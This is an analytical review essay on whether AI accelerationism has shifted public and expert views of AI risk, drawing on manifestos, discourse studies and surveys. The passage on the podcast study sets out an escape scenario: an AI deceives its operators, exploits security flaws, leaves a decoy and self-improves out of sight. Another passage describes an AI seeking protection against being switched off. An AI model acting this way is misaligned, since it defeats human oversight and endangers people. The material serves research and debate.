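# Does accelerationism change how people think about AI risk? The evidence on its influence

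## What accelerationists say about AI risk

Accelerationism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that people should develop the technology as fast as possible, and that restraint, whether by law or by agreement among companies, is itself the greater harm. Its best-known form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022. Followers of e/acc define themselves against people who fear catastrophic risk from AI, which means harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. The extreme case is existential risk: extinction, or a permanent loss of human control. (A militant far-right doctrine, whose adherents use violence to hasten the collapse of society, also goes by the name of accelerationism and is a separate thing.)

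Accelerationists make several distinct claims about AI risk, and a person could accept one without the others. These claims therefore have to be described before asking whether the movement has changed what anyone believes, which is a separate question from whether its arguments are sound.

### From Nick Land to the Manifesto

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) draws on Nick Land, a British philosopher who described capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and can overcome its own limits if it intensifies. Readers have taken him to predict that the human species will break up once machines become intelligent enough. The founders of e/acc kept his view of markets and machine intelligence as a single self-propelling process, but were hopeful about its outcome.

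According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022, and several baffled people asked what it was. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out from evidence how to do the most good. Many of them count AI among the gravest threats to humanity. In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

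In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue for the doctrine from physics. They start from Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the process by which matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into entropy. In their account, life does this, and intelligence helps life do it better. Companies and states do it on a larger scale, and markets steer resources towards whichever of them are useful to civilisation. They therefore see capitalism as a form of intelligence, an idea they credit to Land. They conclude that people should speed the process up.

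The last step is the weak one because a physical tendency does not by itself give anyone a reason to help it along. A commenter on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrated this with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because her body's nutrients ought to return to the ecosystem.

Marc Andreessen, who helped create the early web browser Mosaic and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought the outlook to a much larger audience. In June 2023 he published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on the firm's website, a16z. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), he declared his belief in accelerationism, which he defined as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

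The Manifesto is mostly about growth. Andreessen argues that societies that stop growing turn to infighting and decay, and that technology must sustain growth because population and natural resources cannot do so forever. He says free markets are the best way to produce technology because prices gather knowledge that no central planner has. He borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets. His closing list of "patron saints" begins with the Twitter names of Jezos and bayeslord and also includes Land.

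The title of Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" has caused lasting confusion because he used the term to mean something much stronger than its ordinary sense. Techno-optimism ordinarily means expecting technology to do more good than harm, and many people who expect this also want governments to regulate AI.

### The claims about risk

Four claims about risk recur in these texts. Some are about how likely AI is to do great harm. Others are about how to weigh harm against benefit, or which policy to choose once the risks are known. The distinction matters for measuring the movement's influence, because researchers often ask people for their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept every accelerationist argument about regulation and still report the same p(doom).

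**Existential risk is negligible.** This is a claim about probability. In the a16z essay, Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and compete, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, with no more wants than a toaster. He also calls the fear unscientific, saying that its proponents name no observation that would prove it false. The Manifesto lists "existential risk" first among the names for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, without arguing the point.

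Jezos and bayeslord are similarly unalarmed, but they start from nearly the opposite premise. They expect machine intelligence to be a successor to humans, conscious and more capable. They dismiss the worry that it might be intelligent but not conscious, because they think unconscious minds would lose out in evolutionary competition. They also profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence. This statement is a value judgment that machines displacing people would not be such a loss, and it doesn't address how likely that is. Someone who holds this view could think there is a 50% chance that machines will replace humans and still answer "zero" when asked about the chance of doom.

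Outsiders have noticed the ambiguity. In *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, one commenter described most followers as apolitical people who like new technology and consider a rogue AI "vanishingly unlikely". Another replied that many are more openly drawn to the idea of AI as humanity's successor. Verdon's defenders deny that he would welcome the killing of everyone. A commenter in another LessWrong thread, *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, recalled him saying that it would not happen, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. This is an odd basis for a forecast, since an outcome's badness makes it unlikely only if the universe tends toward good outcomes.

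Andreessen dismisses only one part of catastrophic risk, a limit that his critics and admirers both tend to overlook. He calls the risk that AI will turn on people of its own accord negligible, but he grants that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI to do harm ("no question"), and he mentions bioweapons. He answers that the law already forbids such acts and that defenders will have AI too.

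**If there is a risk, competition handles it better than the state.** This is a claim about policy, but it implies that disaster is less likely under many competing developers than under central control. Jezos and bayeslord support it with Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a result from evolutionary biology. In the form they use, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulators slow adaptation by reducing variety. They add that officials work from crude models and incomplete information, and that a hierarchy has no protection if the people at its top become corrupt.

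Accelerationists rely on Fisher's theorem more than it justifies. Fitness in Fisher's sense means success at leaving descendants, which can differ from human welfare. Selection also improves a population over many rounds because some members survive each one, whereas the feared AI accident would leave nobody to learn from it. The commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought the whole disagreement depended on whether one believes in "the inherently aligning behavior of markets", meaning that competition alone would push AI systems towards what people want. That seems right for Verdon's side of the movement, but less so for Andreessen, who thinks AI has no goals to align.

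**Delay costs lives.** This claim belongs to the weighing of harm against benefit. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. He offers no figures, but the structure of the argument is easy to make explicit. Let B be the number of people whom a delay would cost their lives, N the number of people alive, and Δp the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of extinction. Counting only people now living, delay saves lives on balance if

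Δp × N > B.

Suppose, using an invented figure, that a year's delay causes one million deaths because cures come too late. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. Because such a small reduction is enough, the argument about lives succeeds only if one of the other arguments also holds, either that the risk is tiny to begin with or that delay does nothing to reduce it. The charge of murder has moral force on its own, but as a reason against all delay it depends on a probability that Andreessen defends elsewhere and does not quantify.

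**Regulation entrenches incumbents or hands the lead to China.** Both claims are about policy. Andreessen supports the first with an old distinction from the economics of reform movements. During American Prohibition, the "Baptists" sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and the "Bootleggers" stood to profit from the ban. He argues that Bootleggers tend to win, and cites the banking reforms after the 2008 crisis, which left the largest banks larger. In AI, the Bootleggers would be companies that want rules to keep out competitors. He says this happens "even when the Baptists are right", so the argument about capture does not depend on the risk being small, and a person with a high p(doom) could accept all of it.

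He considers a different danger the greatest, that "China wins global AI dominance". His recommendation to build as fast as possible follows only if building faster does not increase the other risk by more than it reduces this one. He also argues that a ban could not work because AI is code that anyone can learn to write, and that only a totalitarian world government could suppress it.

### Defensive acceleration

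Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with *My techno-optimism*. He agrees with much of the accelerationist case. He thinks even a decade's delay does great harm, citing a century of rising life expectancy, interrupted only temporarily by two world wars. But he writes that AI differs from inventions like the telephone because it is a new type of mind that may overtake the human one, and that it could cause human extinction.

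Buterin bases this on an argument known as instrumental convergence. Whatever final goal a highly intelligent system has, it can pursue that goal better with more resources and with protection against being switched off or attacked, and humans both occupy resources and pose a threat. The argument doesn't require AI to be alive or to have evolved, so Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster doesn't answer it. Buterin also argues that competition, which accelerationists trust, is one of the forces that would leave humans as the machines' pets, because civilisations that let machines take over decisions would outperform those that insist on human control. Where technology has repaired damage it caused, as with the ozone layer, he credits international agreements and deliberate effort, and explicitly rejects the idea that a "techno-capital machine" was responsible.

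Buterin's alternative is d/acc, in which the d can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He argues that people should speed up protective technologies and consider the direction of progress as well as its pace. *AISN #27*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on AI risk, contrasted this with giving governments control of AI to protect the public. Concentrated power worries Buterin nearly as much as extinction does. When he polled his followers on whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years, a large majority chose delay, whoever the monopolist was. The polls reached only his followers, but even this technology-friendly audience did not treat delay as the worst outcome.

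By January 2025 Buterin had gone further. In a follow-up essay reported by Bitcoinist, he proposed legal liability for harm from AI and, if that proved insufficient, a global "soft pause" on computing hardware. These proposals for restraint place him outside accelerationism as defined above, even though his label also ends in "acc". In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he and Verdon were still arguing over whether anyone can or should steer AI. Counting people who use "acc" labels is therefore an inaccurate way to measure disbelief in existential risk.

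### Four ways to matter

Accelerationism could "change how people think" in at least four senses. The simplest is persuasion, in which a person encounters an argument or message and changes their view because of it. Andreessen aims for this in the Manifesto when he tells readers to study his patron saints, "and you too will become a Techno-Optimist". If persuasion happens, people who have encountered the arguments should afterwards hold different views from otherwise similar people who have not, specifically on the points the arguments address. For example, the toaster comparison should lower p(doom), while the story of the Baptists and the Bootleggers should reduce support for regulation without changing p(doom).

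Selection runs the other way, with people adopting a label or joining a group because they already hold its views. Evidence of selection would be a record of those views from before the label existed. The founders' own account fits this pattern. In a Twitter conversation in March 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that he and his friends began by mocking effective altruists and AI safety: "We bonded over that." In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a blogger at Turing Church describes himself as a "radical libertarian at heart" and writes that e/acc covers the things he used to discuss on the mailing lists of the extropians, an older movement of technological enthusiasts. He looked for reasons not to take the label and found none. These are good examples of selection, but founders and early enthusiasts are the people least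 likely to be converts, so we can learn little from them about those who came later.

Legitimation occurs when an ideology gives people respectable reasons for what they would do anyway, without changing their beliefs. At the end of the a16z essay, Andreessen tells AI engineers that they are heroes whom fear-mongers have painted as reckless villains, and says his firm is thrilled to back as many of them as it can. This gives engineers a moral justification for building products they were going to build regardless, and gives investors one for funding them. Evidence of legitimation would be people acting the same way but changing their justification, such as a company that first opposes a bill because of its cost and later opposes it in the name of saving lives or the race with China. The movement's wealthier allies also spend money on lobbying and elections, which can change laws without changing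 anyone's opinion.

An ideology can also shift which positions count as respectable. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing an interview with Verdon, presents e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to pessimism and as a way to change the stories a society tells about technology. If e/acc succeeded in this, it would influence even people who have never read any e/acc writing. Officials might begin to voice their private doubts about the dangers of AI in public, or stop voicing their fears. To detect this influence, investigators would look for changes in the gap between what people say in confidence and on the record, and for people with no connection to the movement using its vocabulary, such as "doomer".

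### Why a correlation cannot settle the matter

Most of the available evidence is correlational. People who sound accelerationist tend to worry less about AI or to want fewer rules for it. All four routes could produce that pattern, and so could confounding, where a third factor causes both. For example, a libertarian may distrust warnings that end in calls for government action and may also enjoy e/acc, without either attitude causing the other.

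An invented example makes the difficulty exact. Suppose that followers of e/acc give an average p(doom) of 2 per cent and everyone else gives 12. The gap of ten points has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the movement on its followers + gap that would have existed anyway.

Suppose e/acc followers answer 2 per cent to a survey question about AI risk, and other respondents answer 12. If the followers would have answered 3 per cent had they never heard of e/acc, the movement changed their answer by one point, and the other nine points of the gap already existed. If they would have answered 12, the movement accounts for the whole gap. The survey results would be the same in both cases, and nobody can observe what the followers would have answered without e/acc.

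Researchers can narrow the range of explanations by comparing followers of accelerationism with non-followers of the same age, politics and profession, though this removes only the confounders they measured well. They can also question the same people before and after they adopt the label. That helps show which came first, the label or the opinion, but a new job at an AI company in between might explain both.

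Another way to deal with selection is to randomly assign people to read either an accelerationist argument or an unrelated text. Because participants don't choose what they read, the two groups will on average be alike in politics, temperament, financial interest and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The average p(doom) of the group that reads the unrelated text is therefore a good estimate of what the other group's would have been without the argument. If the group that reads the argument ends up with a lower p(doom), by more than chance would explain, then the argument lowered it.

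The experimental method isolates persuasion and mostly doesn't test the other routes of influence. It measures the effect of one text, usually soon after reading, on volunteers, many of whom would never have found it on their own. Researchers also can't randomly assign half of Washington or Silicon Valley to an environment without e/acc, so evidence on legitimation and on what counts as respectable has to come from dated records of what people wrote, said and did before and after the movement reached them.

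## What studies of texts and news coverage show

Accelerationists and their opponents have published many essays, interviews and posts, and journalists have written hundreds of thousands of articles about AI. Researchers can use these texts and their dates to find out which arguments people make, where those arguments conflict, and whether a theme appeared before effective accelerationism began in 2022. They can rarely tell whether a reader changed their mind, because a text doesn't record what its readers came to believe.

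### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, closely read three texts using the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, which comes from the scholar of science Sheila Jasanoff. A sociotechnical imaginary is a group's shared vision of a desirable future, based on shared beliefs about what science and technology can achieve. Institutions keep the vision stable, and people act it out in public. An imaginary is more than a forecast because it affects which policies look possible. A government that imagines AI as a race will fund and legislate differently from one that imagines it as a hazard.

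They chose one text to represent each of three camps. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who fear existential risk, and warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Andreessen's Manifesto represents accelerationists. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who care most about present harms such as surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias.

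Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the texts on four dimensions:

| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Extinction, unless governments intervene | Abundance through growth | Technology that answers to marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Survival and safety, through global coordination | Ambition and achievement, through free markets | Care and shared power, through community leadership |
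| Science and technology | A process that may escape human control | The solution to every material problem | A political activity, which people may refuse |
| Human agency | A narrow window in which to stop | Entrepreneurs, if the state leaves them alone | Organised resistance from below |

Their main finding concerns agency. They read all three organisations or authors as treating the future as fixed unless people adopt one particular remedy, which narrows the range of policies that seem worth discussing. Andreessen rejects technological determinism in principle, yet he presents free markets as the only route to prosperity, so regulatory caution, risk management and state oversight can only be obstacles in his account.

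The charge of determinism is too broad. MIRI's warning is conditional, like an engineer's warning that a bridge will collapse unless someone repairs it, and neither is determinist. Manifestos are also written to press for one course of action, so a researcher who selects manifestos will find that they do. The narrower observation about Andreessen holds up better. He leaves no room for a middle position, such as building quickly while requiring safety tests for the most powerful systems.

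Studying one text per camp can't show how typical each text is. Among accelerationists, for example, Andreessen calls AI a tool with no wants of its own, while Jezos and bayeslord expect it to succeed humanity. If Oldenburg and Papyshev had chosen the 2022 *Notes* instead of the Manifesto, they would have had to describe a different accelerationist future.

The evidence linking these texts to policy is weaker still. Oldenburg and Papyshev see accelerationist rhetoric in President Trump's 2025 executive order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which treats AI as a strategic race. They acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route, and they leave that question to future interviews.

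Their own survey of governments suggests that the idea of inevitability has other sources. They find similar assumptions in Brazil, Russia and China, where officials arrive at them through concerns about economic development or national independence. They also cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive before Andreessen published the Manifesto. Similar language in an official document therefore doesn't show that officials took it from him.

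### Where the arguments part

In a larger study, *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined what optimists and pessimists disagree about, using episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast has featured long interviews with many prominent AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, and a third model compared the results and made the final decision.

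The models sorted premises into five types:

- factual premises, about what is or was the case
- forecasts, about what will happen
- causal premises, about what leads to what
- definitional premises, about what a term covers
- evaluative premises, about what is good or bad

Koçak and colleagues also filled in the unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed. They then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, so they could compare people who had never met.

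One of these pairs sets Andreessen against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for slowing AI down to prevent extinction. Andreessen concludes that fears of uncontrollable AI destroying humanity are unfounded speculation. The models divided his reasoning into ten premises, six of them unstated. Two of the premises make up his familiar charge that the fears are untestable, and so closer to religion than to science. He also argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof, and that the doomsday story is contradictory because the machine must be capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it.

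Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI whose goals conflict with human welfare could deceive its operators and escape. He states all seven premises of his argument, and most are steps in a story. Developers train AI on computers connected to the internet. A system that understands its surroundings and can find security flaws could escape. It would exploit a flaw rather than ask a person for help, because asking is slow and might raise the alarm. It would hide its escape and leave a decoy behind. It could then improve itself on a less closely watched group of computers until it was able to kill everyone.

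The models found four disagreements between the two men and classified two as roots, meaning that settling another disagreement would not resolve them. One root is whether arguments for existential risk have any testable content, which leads to a dispute about what counts as science. The other is whether the story of escape is coherent, which leads to a dispute about how improbable extinction is.

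Yudkowsky and Andreessen each make only part of a case. Yudkowsky's story is specific, and researchers can test some of its steps, such as whether a system finds security flaws or deceives its operators. But nobody could observe the final step and report the result. Nothing in Andreessen's argument concerns the speed of development, so a person could accept all ten premises and still want AI companies to go slowly to protect jobs or privacy.

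Koçak and colleagues repeated this comparison across 9,182 pairs. The models judged that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of them, or 82 per cent. To see which kinds of premise cause the trouble, the researchers compared the disagreements with a baseline. For each pair, the expected share of disagreements of a given type is

expected share = premises of that type in both arguments ÷ all premises in both arguments.

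Andreessen and Yudkowsky have 17 premises between them, of which four are causal, so the expected causal share is 24 per cent. One of their two root disagreements is causal, which makes the actual share 50 per cent. Averages over all the pairs with at least one identifiable disagreement give the following picture:

| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
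| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts. The large number of pairs overstates the amount of independent evidence, because the pairs reuse the same 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs, and still found an excess of disagreements about causes and forecasts.

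The size of the excess is less certain, because the models labelled premises and disagreements in separate steps and the labels don't always match. For example, the models labelled the dispute between Andreessen and Yudkowsky over the likelihood of extinction a forecast, but they had not given that label to any premise in either man's argument. This mismatch may account for some of the excess of forecasts in the table. Two doctoral students checked the extraction of 200 arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check how the disagreements were classified.

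The method can detect disagreements about values when people express them. In a separate debate about AI companions, a third of disagreements were about values, compared with 16 per cent in the debate about existential risk. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, for instance, held that human contact is preferable to a chatbot, though he did not dispute measurements suggesting that a chatbot makes lonely people feel better. However, the companion debate contained few arguments, so the higher share there could be due to chance.

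If the dispute about existential risk is mainly about causes and forecasts, evidence and argument could in principle change people's minds, so accelerationists could persuade people. This doesn't show that they have, and it doesn't rule out legitimation. An investor who wants to fund AI companies has good reason to say in public that AI is controllable, and the models would record that claim as a causal premise. Koçak and colleagues note that they study expressed reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning behind an opinion. They add that their models also recover unstated values, but the models infer only what an argument logically requires, so they would miss the speaker's financial stake.

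### Optimists who are not accelerationists

The podcast study also helps show how common accelerationist arguments are among people who doubt existential risk. Koçak and colleagues grouped the optimists' arguments by the mechanism they relied on. They counted 29 optimistic arguments about whether people can engineer and control an AI's motives. The most common, with six arguments from five speakers, was that AI did not evolve and so lacks the drives that would make it a threat. Andreessen uses the same reasoning when he compares AI to a toaster.

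The argument most characteristic of effective accelerationism, that competition keeps AI safe, was rarer. Three arguments from two speakers relied on rivalry among advanced AIs to stop any one of them from dominating, and another relied on open-source software and competition among developers. That is four out of 29. (The count covers control of AI only. Claims about China or about rules that protect large companies belong to other debates.)

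Even someone who makes these arguments may not be an accelerationist. The computer scientist Yann LeCun told Fridman that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use the good ones against them. He also expects developers to start with systems about as smart as a cat and add safeguards as the systems get smarter. His trust in rivalry between AI systems sounds like Verdon's, but his reassurance depends on gradual progress, which is hard to reconcile with wanting AI to advance as fast as possible.

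Eight other optimists argued that the danger to civilisation comes from human misuse, not from machines with a will of their own. The models classified this view as optimism about existential risk, but someone who holds it might favour strict regulation. Counting every optimist in the corpus as an accelerationist would therefore exaggerate the movement's presence.

### Acceleration in the news and on Twitter

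In *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, Gilardi and colleagues examined the volume and sentiment of news about AI and proposed four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. Their scheme puts effective accelerationism on the same level as much older concerns, but a narrative can be distinct and still take up little of the coverage.

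Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) mention this scheme in *Method, Mind, and Morality* but started from the data instead. They collected 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1,391,195 tweets from Verified accounts up to April 2023, all containing a term related to AI. A computer represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and then searched for building blocks that could be combined to form these lists. The researchers named each building block based on the words nearest to it.

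The results show that counting words can be a misleading way to track accelerationism. One newspaper topic is called "Acceleration", but its nearest words include "accelerated" and "postpandemic", so it seems to reflect coverage of the pace of change, not of accelerationist doctrine. Another, "X-risk Campaigns", has "doomsday" among its nearest words, but also "autonomous_weapons" and "campaign_to_stop", which suggests that reports on campaigns against military robots contributed to it.

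The Twitter data are also a poor place to look for e/acc. They end six months before the Manifesto. The researchers preferred Verified accounts because these more reliably belonged to real people and organisations, a choice that probably under-represents a movement whose founders wrote under pseudonyms. (A comparison with tweets from other accounts gave similar topics, with more noise.)

Anthis and colleagues conducted 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found participants through LinkedIn events about AI, and half of the participants lived in the United States. From the interviews and the texts, the researchers identified three recurring debates in the field: how to build AI, whether it is more like a tool or a co-worker, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up.

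Some participants who wanted speed had set the question of risk aside rather than weighing the risks and finding them small. "I think I already have my ethics covered," said a participant whom the researchers call Richard. Another, Sergio, said that he switches off completely when he hears a word like "catastrophic". Such people could support an accelerationist policy without having an opinion on p(doom) for an accelerationist to change. Davood, a third participant, saw no conflict between ethics and profit because he thought customers would refuse an untrustworthy product. His view resembles the accelerationist trust in markets, but he attributed it to his own experience.

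Anthis and colleagues say they did not measure whether ways of framing AI change its development, but they suggest how warnings might speed it up. An advocate might say that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate it. As the message spreads, people drop the call for regulation, and investors hear only that an important technology is about to arrive. Their example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has described Yudkowsky as critical in the decision to found the company. If this mechanism is common, some of the enthusiasm for rapid development comes from the writings of accelerationism's opponents rather than from accelerationists.

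### Are the camps real?

All of this research sorts people or texts into groups, and the analyst may have partly created those groups. An analyst who begins with three camps will place every text in one of them. The number of groups varies by study. Oldenburg and Papyshev have three, Gilardi and colleagues have four, and Koçak and colleagues divide conclusions into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral. Anthis and colleagues describe a dimension that runs from slower to faster. Accelerationism is a separate category in only two of these four schemes.

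The objection applies most to Oldenburg and Papyshev, because they chose their camps before they read the texts. They acknowledge that each camp includes people who differ in politics, profession and geography, and they leave those differences for later work. Such a scheme can also miss views like those in Buterin's essay. He agrees with Andreessen about the harm caused by delay and with MIRI that AI could cause human extinction, so he would fit badly in either camp.

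The podcast data allow a better test, because the models labelled each conclusion rather than each person. Of the 1,047 conclusions that touched on more than one topic, 174 were more optimistic about some topics than others. The roboticist Sergey Levine, for example, argued that today's systems are dangerous because they are unreliable and people misuse them, not because they are too capable. The models labelled his conclusion optimistic about extinction risk and pessimistic about safety and reliability. Some guests reached both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk itself, and Koçak and colleagues had to exclude 40 pairs of opposing arguments because both arguments came from the same person.

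Despite this objection, people who take opposite positions on extinction usually do mean to deny what the other side asserts. On existential risk, 82 per cent of the opposing pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 per cent in the debate about jobs and 26 per cent in the debate about relationships. But the analyst may be adding the assumption that someone's position on extinction predicts their views on everything else.

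The interviews give mixed evidence that people divide into camps. When participants discussed moral questions, they tended to emphasise either benefits or risks and seldom combined them, as one would expect if the camps were real. But a participant called Raymond warned in 2021 against enslaving something more powerful than ourselves, and in 2023 hoped that AI might pull humanity out of a "downward spiral". A researcher could have put him in either camp, depending on which statement they quoted.

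### Before and after the movement

Dates help somewhat to separate selection from persuasion. In 2021 Richard told the interviewers that the most ethical course would be to "perpetuate fully sapient and sentient intelligence". The following year, Jezos and bayeslord based their doctrine on much the same value. Richard can't have learned it from e/acc, which did not yet exist, although he may have drawn on the same older ideas as its founders. One interview can't establish how common the view was, but it shows that e/acc had potential recruits in the industry who would not have needed persuading.

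Thirteen people took part in both rounds of interviews, and e/acc got its name between the two. Any change in their views would be hard to attribute to e/acc, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same interval and gave everyone in the field a new reason to reconsider. The participants did grow more worried about keeping up with AI, which the researchers connect with the arrival of ChatGPT and similar systems.

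The podcast covers a longer period. The odds that a guest's conclusion was pessimistic were about 47 per cent higher after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than before. That figure combines all topics, and no single topic shows a reliable change. It is also a poor measure of accelerationism's effect. Fridman may have invited different guests as public interest shifted, and pessimism might have risen further without the movement's arguments against it. Still, the trend runs against the accelerationists and doesn't support the claim that they won the argument among prominent figures in AI.

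None of these studies follows e/acc accounts on X, where the movement grew. Old posts there could show what people thought before they adopted the label. If someone's views began to change after they started reading e/acc accounts but before they adopted the label, that would suggest the accounts persuaded them.

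## What surveys of the public show

Unlike texts, surveys can show how many people outside the movement want AI to advance as fast as possible, and whether those people worry less about it. Researchers can't usefully ask about effective accelerationism by name, because too few people would recognise it. In *Pulse*, a survey of American adults by the think tank Rethink Priorities, about 12 per cent of people claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 1 or 2 per cent could explain it even loosely. Eight per cent claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

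Public awareness of e/acc, a newer movement, is probably lower still. Few people who tell pollsters that AI should speed up can have knowingly got the idea from e/acc, though some may have picked up its arguments second-hand. Surveys of the public therefore measure how accelerationist opinions and opinions about risk are related among people who mostly belong to neither camp.

### A stance called "AI acceleration"

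Rethink Priorities questioned 4,890 adults between July and September 2024. Among other things, the researchers asked how far people agreed with three stance items, which are survey statements that each sum up a whole position. In the researchers' own paraphrase, the three positions were:

- AI risk: advanced AI could come to pose a significant danger to humanity, so it calls for research, regulation or pauses in development
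- AI ethics: harms such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy should get more attention than speculative harms
- AI acceleration: people should develop AI as quickly as possible to secure its benefits, rather than worrying about harms

Americans agreed most with the first statement, also agreed with the second, and tended to disagree with the third. Rethink Priorities measured how the answers were related using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks respondents by their agreement with each statement and measures how closely two rankings match, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical). Acceleration correlated at −.34 with risk and −.18 with ethics, while risk and ethics correlated at +.49.

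A correlation of −.34 is weak. Its square is about .12, so differences in people's ranking on the risk statement account for only about 12 per cent of the differences in their ranking on acceleration. Many respondents must have agreed with both statements or rejected both.

Rethink Priorities also reported a "probability of superiority", the chance that a randomly chosen adult would rate one statement above another. A value of 50 per cent means that neither statement has an advantage. In its usual form the measure counts ties as half:

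probability of superiority = share who rate A above B + ½ × share who rate them equally.

The risk and ethics statements scored about 73 per cent against acceleration. Rethink Priorities took this to mean that 73 per cent of the public would agree more with the cautious statements. If the score counts ties as half, the true share could be smaller. For example, the score would also be 73 per cent if 60 per cent of people preferred the risk statement, 26 per cent rated the two equally and 14 per cent preferred acceleration.

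The second wave of Pulse, which Rethink Priorities ran between February and April 2025, reports average scores from 2,818 people, who responded to the statements on a scale from −3 to +3. Half of them saw a new, plain version of the ethics statement without the comparison to speculative harms, and the other half saw the original.

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Ethics (plain version) | 1.4 |
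| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculation | 1.0 |
| AI acceleration | −0.3 |

On average, the public mildly rejected acceleration. An average of −0.3 would result if a large minority of 35 per cent favoured acceleration (+1) and the other 65 per cent opposed it (−1). It would also result if 70 per cent answered 0 and the rest −1, with nobody in favour. The average can't distinguish between these cases, though the difference would matter to a politician.

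The survey's respondents had volunteered for online panels. Rethink Priorities corrected for this by estimating each demographic group's answers and weighting the groups by their share of the population, but volunteers may still differ from other people in ways that demographics miss. Open Philanthropy, a foundation aligned with e/acc's rival, effective altruism, funded the first wave. This means that people outside the accelerationist movement wrote the accelerationist statement, though it doesn't affect the calculations. Andreessen, who concedes that criminals and hostile states will misuse AI, might object to the part about not worrying.

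### Who leans towards acceleration

Women were more negative about acceleration than men in both waves, and agreed more with the cautious statements. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) found that every age group disagreed with acceleration on balance and that older people disagreed most. By early 2025, adults aged 18 to 24 had become slightly favourable towards acceleration on average.

Asian American adults were the only other group with a slightly favourable average in 2025. They also reported more worry about AI than white adults, which Rethink Priorities found surprising. But the two attitudes are compatible, since a person can fear what AI will do to their job and still think the country has to build it quickly.

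The differences between parties suggest that support for acceleration is not simply the reverse of concern about risk. Agreement with the cautious statements rose steadily from Republicans to Independents to Democrats. If support for acceleration were simply the reverse, Independents should have fallen in the middle on that too, but they were about as negative about acceleration as Democrats.

Gender and age are among the confounders that make the −.34 correlation hard to interpret. Women and older people score higher on risk and lower on acceleration, which would produce some negative correlation on its own. General optimism about technology could produce a larger one in the same way.

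### What the wording contributes

The acceleration statement combines two opinions, that AI should develop as fast as possible and that people should not dwell on its harms. Someone who wants fast development but worries about the harms has no good way to answer it. This alone can create a negative correlation between responses to the acceleration and risk statements.

Suppose half the public wants AI to go faster and half is worried about it, and that the two opinions are unrelated, so a quarter of the public holds each combination. Suppose too that everyone reads the acceleration statement literally and agrees only if they want speed and are not worried. A quarter of the public then agrees with acceleration, none of them worried. For two yes-or-no opinions, the correlation is

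(share holding both − product of the two shares) ÷ product of the two standard deviations,

which here is (0 − 0.25 × 0.5) ÷ (0.433 × 0.5) = −.58. The wording has produced a stronger correlation than the one Rethink Priorities found, although wanting speed and being worried have nothing to do with each other in this example.

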